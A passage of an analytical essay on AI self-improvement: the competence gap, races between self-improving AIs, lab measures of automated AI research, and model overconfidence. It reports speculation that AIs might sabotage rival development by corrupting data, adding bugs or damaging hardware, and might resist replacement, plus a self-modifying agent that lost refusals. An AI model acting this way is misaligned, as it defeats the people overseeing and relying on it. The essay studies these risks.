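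A more direct experiment would let agents reject their own changes. Researchers could ask an agent to estimate the probability that each proposed change will make it less safe, then compare its estimates with results from tests it has not seen. Good estimates would support Christiano's claim that judging a successor is ordinary estimation. If agents estimated other things well but were consistently overconfident about changes to themselves, that would support MIRI's case for studying self-modification separately.

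### The cost of declining improvements

An AI could avoid accumulating errors by making fewer changes. Christiano considers an AI that correctly decides it is not sure enough to make any risky change. It keeps its goal but gives up the improvements, while "competitors will race ahead" and allow their systems' values to change. Research on stable self-improvement done ahead of time might save the careful side some time.

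Christiano answers that people can delegate this problem too, because an AI that matches human reasoning can also assess reliability and build reliable systems as well as people can. The remaining question is how much time people would save by doing the work before they need it. His intuition is that it would not be much, and he did not think anyone had made a strong argument otherwise.

But small delays can become large gaps if improvements compound. A rival that makes 20 gains of 30% becomes 190 times as efficient as it was at the start. A careful AI that batches its changes, and so works 12.5% more slowly, makes 17.5 such gains in the same time. It becomes about 99 times as efficient, or roughly half as efficient as its rival. An AI that rejects every other gain becomes 13.8 times as efficient, about a fourteenth of the rival's level. The delay from batching does little harm when the careful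 AI has no competition, but it could decide a close race.

An AI can also miss good designs by rejecting every change that makes it temporarily worse. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line of descent.

### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

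Salib thinks AIs will avoid improving themselves, largely because of how training shapes goals. An AI rewarded for making paper clips, for example, may come to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward. It can train a successor with the same reward, but the successor may discover that casting metal is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The first AI cannot copy its goal into the successor, because nobody knows how to locate a goal inside a trained model. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

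In a real example he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. The AI learned to value keys for their own sake, so when the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Salib argues that whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. He thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level AI, "at least if AIs have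 their way".

An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would go further before stopping. If it could solve alignment before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to stop. Salib considers this unlikely, and thinks it would be good news for people if it were likely, because alignment would then be easier than the AI research they already do. He makes an exception for narrow systems that don't understand their own goals. People might use such systems to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger.

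Critics have objected that many improvements do not require building a new agent. An AI could run on faster processors, learn more about the world, make copies of itself or build specialised tools. With that greater ability, it could then make deeper changes safely.

Salib replies that even exact copies can come into conflict. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will also want to do the bending itself, and the two will compete for metal. Faster hardware is less risky, but an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice. Running much faster might also change how the AI behaves. He thinks the safer improvements are less likely to transform an AI's abilities. One critic suggests that an AI could delete each copy after a short time and prevent it from copying itself, which would remove much of the danger of conflict.

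The experiments partly support both sides. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without changing the language model, so this kind of improvement can be large. But the coding agent that lost almost half of its refusals also used an unchanged model. An AI could therefore change its behaviour considerably even if it only added notes and tools.

### Races between self-improving AIs

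An AI that would prefer to delay improving itself may still feel pressure to go ahead if its rivals do not wait. *Self-improvement races*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that AIs willing to take risks can improve faster because they can use every change that will probably work, while a cautious AI can use only those it is sure of.

According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from properties that all programs share or all lack. So no general test can determine whether an arbitrary successor pursues a particular goal. An AI can still limit itself to successors it can prove correct, but it will have fewer to choose from.

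CLR thinks such races could be worse between AIs than between countries. People in rival countries have fairly similar values, so each side may prefer the other's victory to losing control of its own AI. An AI whose rival has completely different goals has less to lose by taking risks with its own goals.

To see how much this matters, suppose that AIs A and B are racing. If they take equal care, each wins half the time. If only one takes risks, it wins 80% of the time. An AI that takes risks has a 30% chance of losing its goal along the way. A values its own victory at 100 if it keeps its goal, and a victory by any AI that has lost its goal at 0. With these invented numbers, A can expect the following results:

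| Value to A of a win by B with B's goal intact | Both careful | Only A takes risks | Only B takes risks | Both take risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 56 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 | 75 | 66 | 48 | 52.5 |
| 80 | 90 | 72 | 65 | 63 |

If B's victory is worth nothing to A, A does better by taking risks whatever B does. If B reasons the same way, both take risks and each can expect 35, instead of the 50 each could expect if both were careful. If B's victory is worth 80 to A, A does better by being careful whatever B does. If it is worth 50, A does better by matching B's choice. Salib suggests that AI development may have this last form, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt because neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

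CLR allows that AIs may be better than people at negotiating compromises. Salib adds that they might be able to show one another their plans by revealing their code, as the programs in Critch's Prisoner's Dilemma do. There may also be few AIs at first, and the first one able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with.

However, people would probably keep building more capable AIs. Salib suggests that existing AIs might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. They would also have a motive that people lack, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI could therefore be very cautious about creating successors and still be dangerous to the people who rely on it.

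## Whether skill at building AI runs ahead of skill at keeping it on its goals

Salib's prediction that AIs will hold back from improving themselves depends on the order in which they gain their abilities. Dewey raised a similar question in a 2014 comment on Christiano's post. He thought an AI might do most of the work of designing AI before it became a human-level reasoner in Christiano's sense. Such an AI could improve itself, but it might not solve the problem of approving successors, and it might take risks that people would not want.

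Dewey called this a "competence gap" and credited the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used it in private correspondence. According to the wiki entry *Competence gap* on Issawiki, Dewey seems to have been the first to use the term online.

### Two skills in one system

The competence gap is the difference between an AI's skill at designing more powerful AIs and its skill at making them do what it wants. Dewey imagined an AI specialised in computer science and mathematics that would be better than people at both, or would change too quickly for people to help it effectively.

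The drug company's AI could become better at making itself faster than at keeping its goal, because it gets far more practice at the first. When it rewrites its search routine, it learns within an hour whether the new routine is faster. If a rewrite makes it give less weight to long-term safety, the first sign may be liver damage in patients years later.

A gap does less harm if the AI knows about it. In the earlier example, a good successor is worth 100, a bad one −2,000 and the present system 20. Suppose only 80% of the AI's designs keep its goal. If the AI knows this, it values a handover at −320 and keeps the present system. If it believes that 97% keep the goal, it values a handover at 37 and goes ahead, but the result is still −320 on average.

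An AI that is better at building AIs than at keeping them on their goals can leave its makers stuck, even if it is cautious. Issawiki gives the example of a team whose AIs with an IQ of 80 are aligned, but which runs into alignment problems when it trains AIs with an IQ of 81. The team can see that the new AIs are misaligned, but neither the people nor the older AIs can fix them in a reasonable time.

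Some ways of restricting an AI could widen the gap. One proposal, "STEM AI", would confine an AI to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Issawiki quotes the objection that such an AI would advance technology without helping people understand alignment, because it could not do alignment work. That is a serious drawback if people mainly want their first advanced AI to help them build the second.

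### When early research would gain nothing

Yudkowsky agreed with Dewey that the competence gap was the main issue. He then described an AI for which doing the research beforehand would clearly have no advantage. It would have to be as smart as all the mathematicians who could have worked on the problem, and faster, and it would have to have reached that level without improving itself. Its makers would also have to have given it sound preferences about what should govern any method it invented for staying stable.

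He called this the "zero level" and thought the real gap was much larger, though he gave no estimate. His concession is also narrower than it seems, because the last condition requires people to have already solved much of what MIRI wanted to study.

The gap between the two skills determines how much time early research would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory of stable self-modification would take 100 researcher-years. An AI equal to 50 researchers working at ten times human speed would finish it in about ten weeks, so people would lose little by waiting. If the AI is that productive at programming but only a hundredth as productive at such theory, it would need 20 years, and it could redesign itself many times before it had a safe way to do so.

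Dewey was somewhat sceptical that stable self-improvement was the best problem to work on at the time. He would have judged early research mostly by whether it drew in people who would later have useful skills and influence. He thought the Löbian obstacle had done well by that standard, since it had arguably helped to attract Fallenstein, Soares, and mathematicians such as Weaver. This reason for starting early holds even if an AI could later do all the mathematics, but it applies equally to any other problem that attracts good people.

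### Whether a good designer would understand its own motives

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how hard it is to design a powerful AI that does what the original AI wants. Yudkowsky saw this as a "super-hard problem". Christiano thought it was easier than that, especially once people had built one AI that did what they wanted. He accepted that an AI could plausibly be better at building AI than at keeping it on its goals, because he expected AIs to be better at some things than at others and nobody knew which abilities would come first.

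But he thought it would be surprising for an AI to understand why it can do so much without understanding why it is motivated to do the right things. An AI that designs other AIs will probably design ones similar to itself, using the same insights. If it can tell which of them would be effective, it should also be able to tell that it is effective itself. The gap in its understanding would also have to persist even though the AI wanted to close it and could ask people who knew the answer.

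The argument is strongest for an AI that designs successors by understanding them. A designer can also succeed by trying many changes and keeping those that score well, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Such a designer may know that a successor is effective without knowing why, and so may learn nothing about its motives.

Christiano assumed that the people who built the first AI would understand why it was motivated to do the right things. Such people are also hard to find today, because developers of language models mostly have to infer a model's goals from what it does. If an AI asked them to explain its motives, they could only guess. People who build AI are therefore also better at building it than at keeping it on its goals, and an AI that learned both skills from them might well have the same weakness.

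Christiano had already considered a related worry in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. If people leave an important pattern of reasoning out of the first AI, the AI may regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that also reject it. Those successors could be effective reasoners but unable to reason about their own behaviour.

He doubted this would happen, because an effective reasoner will provisionally accept any pattern that leads to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. People have also argued over the rules of logic and adjusted them to fit the facts. If the missing pattern helps predict how AIs behave, the AI should learn it from its wrong predictions.

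This is a good reply as long as the AI sees the results of its predictions. The drug company's AI can correct a bad rule for predicting whether compounds will dissolve, because it tests compounds every day. But it may have no similar results to help it correct a bad rule for predicting what a successor will do once people stop checking the successor's work.

In the same thread, Fallenstein thought the main disagreement was whether people could build a suitable first AI and know that it was suitable. If they could not, a small competence gap would not be very reassuring.

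### Compilers, EURISKO and the first improvements

One of Yudkowsky's conditions for the zero level was that the AI had not improved itself on the way. He did not expect this to hold, because he thought AI would probably help with low-level improvements before it reached human level. Fallenstein recounts that Yudkowsky mentioned compilers and EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb and had helped its creator, Douglas Lenat.

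Christiano was sceptical of this example and of claims about EURISKO in general, though he was not sure it mattered to the disagreement. He would not normally have called automating research tasks "low-level self-improvement", but he thought that was only a question of words.

Of the two examples, the compiler translates whatever program it receives without affecting its purpose, while the program that revises its own rules of thumb changes how it will make later choices. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that errors in that part of a system were the most dangerous. An AI that only sped up its makers' programming would therefore break his condition in a fairly harmless way.

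Fallenstein found early self-improvement plausible but was not convinced that it justified MIRI's research, since a protected layer like Milawa's would probably be enough for low-level help. Fallenstein thought that if such help was an important reason to study self-reference, researchers should explore simple devices like this first.

Eight years later, Soares and Bensinger described in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* how MIRI's expectations had changed. Before deep learning succeeded, Yudkowsky's leading guess was a "seed AI", a small, clean program that understands its own code and takes over improving itself. This seemed reasonable in 2003, when no approach to AI worked very well and progress seemed to require an understanding of intelligence. Researchers then found that they could get a great deal of intelligence from large amounts of computation without understanding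 intelligence much better.

Soares and Bensinger conclude that people might "fumble their way" to extremely powerful AI before the AI does much self-improvement. A complicated, messy mind might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it could work out how to redesign itself. Skill at designing AI would then come later than in Dewey's scenario, and an AI could be very dangerous before its successors became an issue.

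They still think self-improvement has a decent chance of mattering early, if the first general reasoners can study their own architecture and gain a large boost from it. They expect a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and align.

Soares and Bensinger present recursive self-improvement mainly as an argument that AI would eventually far surpass people. One commenter thought this misleading because MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself. If the commenter is right, MIRI's early work on self-modification was partly preparation for building that AI, which helps explain why it studied agents with such clean designs.

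Christiano also commented on the post, asking why anyone would expect an AI to be so much better at improving AI than at other work. Yudkowsky had once suggested that people are poor programmers because they have no "codic cortex", a part of the brain specialised for code, as the visual cortex is for sight. Christiano answered that the AI systems now writing code learn to program in much the same styles and with much the same tools as people. In 2022 they seemed likely to reach human level at software at about the same time as at other work.

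He also expected AI to speed up its own development modestly at first and radically only later, which would give people time to see the change coming. If he is right, an AI that excels only at programming and mathematics, as in Dewey's scenario, is unlikely to appear. But an AI could improve at programming, medicine and law together and still be poor at judging successors, because that skill depends on evidence that is scarce in every field.

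Soares replied that his view did not rest on recursive self-improvement, which he said is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge, opaque model. His best guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. He suspected that he or Yudkowsky had previously confused the point at which an AI can improve itself with other points at which its abilities might jump, and he apologised.

### What the laboratories have measured

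Skill at building AI is now fairly easy to measure, and AI companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats whenever it releases a Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

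In Christiano's units, a 3-fold speed-up equals about four successive gains of 30%, and a 52-fold speed-up equals about fifteen. But these speed-ups are for one small program, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a company can build a better AI. Suppose running that kind of code takes half the time of a research project and planning takes the other half. A 3-fold speed-up in the code then makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it just under twice as fast.

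The test measures skill at building capability when people have set the goal and the standard of success beforehand. Anthropic describes Claude as good at running experiments to reach a goal that someone else has chosen, and says it now finds mistakes that some of the world's best engineers missed in their own code. This ability would help an AI check a successor's code for ordinary bugs, but a successor with faultless code can still have the wrong goal.

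A few months later, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the 26% could be too high if they tend to attribute people's decisions to Claude. But a steady bias of that kind would not by itself produce such a large rise.

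This figure also measures skill at building AI. It is a single percentage for all research and development, so it cannot show a competence gap, which would mean Claude is better at some parts of that work than at others. It is relevant to Christiano's timetable, though. He thought bugs would not be catastrophic until AI did most of the work of designing AI. Leading a quarter of the research suggests that this point may be close, although leading research is not the same as doing most of the design work.

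OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in the same month. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, noted that it appeared alongside an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both discussed recursive self-improvement. Willison also observed that use of coding agents had grown rapidly among OpenAI's researchers in 2026, as it had almost everywhere else.

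In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

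The intern is also evidence of skill at building AI, but the interventions make that evidence harder to interpret. If a person stepped in because the agent was pursuing a bad idea, the success depended partly on human judgement, which it did not if the person only granted access to a computer. We would learn more about the gap between skill at building AI and skill at keeping it on its goals from a count of interventions by type than from the success rate.

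Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less well-defined work. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 tackled research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a robustness check.

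This study is the best evidence here that agents' engineering skill can exceed their judgement. It measures skill at building AI, but on questions where no automatic score could guide the agents. It has only two cases, and agents that normally satisfied the authors 78% of the time would fail both about one time in twenty. The agents also did not have to judge a successor.

Other researchers have had AI work on alignment problems. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on automated researchers that mitigate alignment failures, a test of how well AI can fix known failures. Anthropic reported that AI agents outdid experienced researchers' ideas on some safety benchmarks, which is evidence of the same skill. These results are evidence against the most extreme form of the gap, in which AI becomes excellent at engineering but remains useless at alignment.

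Benchmarks made from known faults don't show how well AI deals with failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose a design has ten faults and researchers know about six. An agent that fixes 95% of the known faults and none of the others will do very well on such a benchmark, but it will have fixed only 57% of all the faults. If it then approves the design because of its score, its success at repairing known faults will have made it overconfident.

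### Measuring how well an AI judges an untested successor

None of these results measures how well an AI judges an untested successor. Researchers can time code to see whether it runs faster, and they can test for a failure they know how to reproduce. But when an AI has to decide whether a new design will keep its goal, nobody yet knows the right answer. People may not learn it afterwards either, because a successor with a slightly different goal can do good work for years.

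Christiano's essay on learning and logic implies that the same difficulty could widen the gap, because companies can train AIs millions of times on tasks that are scored automatically, but not on the long-term worth of successors. This is a stronger reason to expect a gap than the idea that AI has a special talent for code.

Researchers could measure the gap by testing both skills in the same AI and comparing it with human experts. They might prepare 200 candidate successors and change the goals of 40, using several methods. The AI and the experts would see the same code, training data and early test results. Both would estimate the chance that each candidate had kept its goals and decide which to approve. In a separate task, both would try to make a system 30% more efficient.

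Suppose the experts take 20 days over the improvement and wrongly approve eight of the 40 altered candidates. An AI that took only two days could then produce any of these results:

| Altered candidates the AI approves | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | The AI is ahead of the experts at both skills |
| 8 of 40 | It judges as well as they do but builds ten times as fast |
| 24 of 40 | It has the kind of gap Dewey feared |

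The AI could score zero by approving nothing, so researchers would also have to count the good candidates it rejected. They would need to look at its probabilities too, because these affect whether it hands over. An AI that gave the altered candidates a 70% chance of having kept their goals would be expressing uncertainty, and with the earlier payoffs it would not hand over to any of them. If it gave them a 99% chance, it would hand over to them all.

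The two sides would disagree about the middle result. The AI would judge successors as well as people do, which is what Christiano's definition requires of its estimates. But if it builds ten times as fast as the experts and misjudges the same share of its designs, it will install harmful successors ten times as often, unless it uses some of the time it saves to check its work more carefully. Yudkowsky could fairly call that a gap, and Christiano could fairly answer that people would have made the same mistakes more slowly.

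Goals that researchers alter on purpose may be easier to detect than goals that change by accident, so a good score would not be conclusive. Some candidates should also be much more capable than the AI judging them, since Yudkowsky and Fallenstein worried most about that case. Researchers could ask an older model to assess early versions of a newer one and predict how it would go wrong, then compare the predictions with what people later observed. The older model's training data would have to end before anyone wrote about the newer one.

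Such a test would use real successors, but there are few. If only 80% of the successors an AI approved kept their goals, ten approvals in a row would still all be right about one time in nine. To detect rarer faults, researchers would have to rely on the artificial candidates, because they can make as many of those as they can afford to train.

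## Whether the problem will be solved on the way to human-level AI

Christiano expected researchers to solve stable self-improvement while building human-level AI. If he is right, an AI that can do most of its makers' research will also judge its successors well, and any competence gap will be small or brief. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as a solution.

### A theory or a skill

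"Solved" can mean either that people have a theory of when a reasoner should trust itself and its successors, or that AI systems judge their successors well even though nobody has such a theory. Suppose the drug company's AI examines 200 successor designs, approves the 100 that would keep its goal and rejects the 100 that would not. If neither the AI nor its makers can explain how it tells them apart, the problem would count as solved only in the second sense.

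In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano suspects that people will have to work out how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence before they can build a human-level reasoner. That would be true if people wrote the AI's reasoning by hand, because they can't program what they don't understand. But his agent needs only to have this skill, and training can produce a skill that nobody can explain, as it has with language models that write good code.

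Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that the theory "might not be developed by default". They thought that an AI built from poorly understood rules of thumb might become superintelligent, and that its makers would then probably be unable to align it.

They also thought people need a theory in order to delegate. Someone who understands probability theory can ask an AI for faster ways to approximate its ideal method of updating beliefs. Someone who has never heard of it could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble judging the answer. Computer vision work is easier to delegate because people can look at the pictures and see whether the system has recognised what is in them.

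If AI systems acquire the skill first, people will have to judge it by its results. A good record is a reason to trust an AI's judgement of designs similar to those it has already judged, but a much weaker reason to trust its judgement of a successor unlike any of them. A theory could help with such a successor if people could also show that the AI follows it.

### Standards of reasoning that each AI passes on

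As the previous section described, an AI that wrongly rejects a valid pattern of reasoning may build successors that reject it too. A more capable AI would only remove the pattern more thoroughly. Later versions may find ordinary bugs that earlier ones missed, but they will not find this mistake if they all use the same wrong standard to check their designs.

Christiano answered that a good predictor will adopt whatever patterns predict well. Suppose, for example, that the drug company's AI does not accept multiplication and counts its tablets one by one. An employee tells it that 24 boxes of 30 tablets contain 720, and the AI counts them and gets 720. After a few hundred such correct answers, it has good reason to rely on multiplication, even if it still sees no justification for the rule. It also has a reason to prefer successors that multiply, because they finish sooner.

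Christiano thinks people came to accept logic in a similar way. He would be surprised if human brains were built to accept certain rules. Even if they were, they got that way through natural selection, which involves no logical reasoning.

This is convincing for arithmetic, because wrong answers soon cause trouble, but less so for judgements about risks that have never materialised. Suppose two AIs make identical everyday forecasts, but the first thinks a new kind of design has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and the second thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. Both value a disaster at −1,000,000 and a year without one at 100. The first AI values a year's use of the design at about −900 and rejects it. The second values it at about 90 and goes ahead.

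Ten years without a disaster would be little evidence of which estimate is right. Such a record is only about 1% more likely if the lower estimate is right, which slightly favours the less cautious AI. It would take a disaster to show that that AI was wrong.

Christiano could reply that an AI can learn about rare failures from other fields. Suppose the less cautious AI assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year to each of 5,000 different kinds of failure that have never happened before, in bridges, medicines, power grids and so on. It would then expect about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them within ten years. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, about 50 will happen in that time, and the AI will learn that it has been underestimating these risks. The AI can therefore use ordinary prediction to correct a general habit of dismissing new dangers, but it can't use it to establish whether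 a far more capable successor is as risky as a new bridge or much riskier.

An AI can also predict perfectly and still choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent that uses standard causal reasoning treats its copy's choice as fixed, and whatever that choice is, the agent gets more by betraying. Both agents therefore betray and get 1 each, although they were bound to make the same choice and could have got 3 each by cooperating. Each correctly predicts that the other will betray, so they have no failed prediction to make them reconsider. They may notice that agents who reason differently do better, but they will still think that betrayal was the better response to what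 their copy did.

Soares and Fallenstein think this kind of reasoning could be good enough to support a smarter-than-human AI and still lead it to act undesirably. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, even though they agree about what the two agents will do. An AI that runs many copies of itself, or works alongside its own successors, would face such choices more often than people do. Christiano's answer would not ensure that an AI given the wrong standard for these choices ever discovered the mistake.

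### What models know about their own reliability

If good self-trust comes with general ability, today's AI systems should already be fairly good at judging when they are right and when they will succeed. Researchers measure this by calibration and discriminatory power, which is high if a model gives higher probabilities to tasks it goes on to complete than to tasks it fails.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and to update their predictions as they worked through multi-step tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models, where they tended to be.

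Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through the longer tasks. Models trained to reason at length before answering did about as well as other models, or worse. The growing overconfidence is a bad sign for an AI that has to decide whether to continue a long project, such as designing its own successor, because it may be most overconfident when it has nearly finished.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. The models chose badly because those probabilities were too high. This is roughly what Christiano's argument implies for a system that can calculate expected values but lacks his agent's accurate estimates.

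When the researchers let models see their own earlier failures, some became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, but others did not. Christiano says people learn from experience how far to trust themselves, and some models can evidently do the same. But those models had failures to learn from, and an AI that approves a harmful successor may not get a second chance.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even larger error in agents that estimated their chance of success after finishing the work. In the worst case, agents using Google's Gemini predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. Adversarial prompting, which pushes an agent to look for faults in its work, reduced the overconfidence without eliminating it.

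People can correct for overconfidence if the agent has some discriminatory power and they know its record. The table gives an invented breakdown of 100 tasks with the same averages as the Gemini result:

| Agent's stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| 64% | 50 | 4 | 8% |

Someone with this table can correct the agent's estimates by reading "90%" as 36% and "64%" as 8%, so the estimates are useful even though they are badly wrong at face value. But the correction requires knowing how 100 similar tasks turned out. Nobody has a comparable table for successors, and one based on coding tasks might be wrong for them.

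### Models that judge their own work

Overconfidence is worse if an AI also prefers its own work to better work by others. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading language models of the time could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that models that were better at recognising their own outputs favoured them more.

A model that prefers its own answers isn't biased if those answers really are better. *Breaking the Mirror* describes several ways to check whether they are. Researchers can compare the model's verdicts with human preferences, use tasks with checkable answers, or use models that wrote neither answer as referees. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks because, it points out, a large study of the bias across model families dealt mainly with checkable tasks such as mathematics. Judging a successor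 is closer to an open-ended task, because there are no known correct answers to check the verdict against.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. Models that were more accurate overall were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers in these cases, and the trend was particularly clear among larger models. Having the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced the problem.

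More accurate models may still make fewer bad judgements in total. Suppose that in 40 of 100 comparisons a weak model is wrong and its rival is right, and the weak model prefers its own answer in 20 of those. A strong model might be wrong in only 10 such cases and prefer its own answer in 8. The strong model would make fewer bad judgements, but asking it to look again at a mistake would be less likely to help.

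A successor will often be closely related to the AI that judges it, so a preference for related models would matter too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own answers to some degree. It also scored how much models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured one another, and nine of the 12 scores were positive. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least nine would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that models favour related models.

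These studies are evidence against the idea that models automatically learn how much to trust themselves as they get better at other tasks. Some of the models tested are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better, though Barkan and colleagues found little sign of general improvement. Researchers can measure these errors and sometimes reduce them by showing models their failures or making them reason for longer. That supports Christiano's expectation that ordinary research will make progress on such problems.

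None of the studies asked a model whether a successor would keep its goal. An agent that overestimates its chance of fixing a program might be more cautious about replacing itself, or it might be even more overconfident because it has never done it. An AI that prefers its own answers might approve designs that reason as it does, or it might refuse to be replaced by a better system.

### Judging MIRI's work

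If ordinary research makes AI systems good at judging their successors, MIRI's early theory may not have been needed for that. But in 2014 Dewey valued the theory mostly for drawing capable people into the field. He later spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda for Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the institute's work in 2016.

MIRI submitted five of its best recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the four written papers from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers included Christiano, as well as Steinhardt and Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

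The review is a weaker test of the work on self-modification than it may seem. Four of the five submissions were about logical uncertainty, and the selection favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The only paper on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own was the only one that a reviewer clearly found impressive. Outside reviewers did not assess the fifth result, an unpublished one on logical induction, but Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

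The advisers had a more serious doubt about whether MIRI's work was relevant. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are based on deep learning, so this doubt carries more weight now. Christiano was among the advisers most optimistic about the work, even though he had argued that stable self-improvement was not an especially important problem.

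Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against recommending $1.5 million a year for two years. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and that MIRI could bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field. But it thought MIRI's communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years.

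Dewey (2017) explained his doubts in more detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for research that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, including work on logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. Dewey gave this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other alignment work.

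His main reason was that early advanced AI systems would probably not be understandable in MIRI's terms. He found no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that succeeded, he thought MIRI's theory would have little left to contribute.

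He had also come to think this research was significantly less useful for building the field than other alignment work, because few AI researchers supported it. But he still wanted some of it to continue, at about the scale MIRI then had, because others were unlikely to do it if MIRI stopped. A 10% chance can justify a small programme when failure would be very harmful, but it is a poor reason to make that programme the field's main effort.

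Soares replied that early design choices can be hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That small decision was still causing security faults decades later. Soares thought it would be particularly hard to work out late in development how to direct an AI's thinking at the right problems.

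He also pointed out that Bayesian probability theory helps people design practical learning systems, and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. MIRI had published one such theory, logical induction, in 2016, but nobody has shown that it describes a trained language model.

Christiano added in the comments that logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of ordinary machine learning. He thought the most promising approaches to these problems would apply to both. If so, some work on practical systems would also help MIRI's programme, which makes it harder to say how much the theory needed a separate effort.

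### After MIRI's change of direction

MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that the work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI turned to persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development. Its leaders had concluded that there was too little time for the theory, but this doesn't imply that they agreed with Christiano that people could manage without it.

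People who know the work well still disagree about its value. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and argued that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. In the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), an early contributor to the field wrote that the work has little connection to aligning the AIs people are building now and is "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy.

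Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated to be explained by a theory as simple as those in physics. Someone replied that motion and living things also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. That is a good reason not to rule out such a theory, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one before AI systems start designing their successors.

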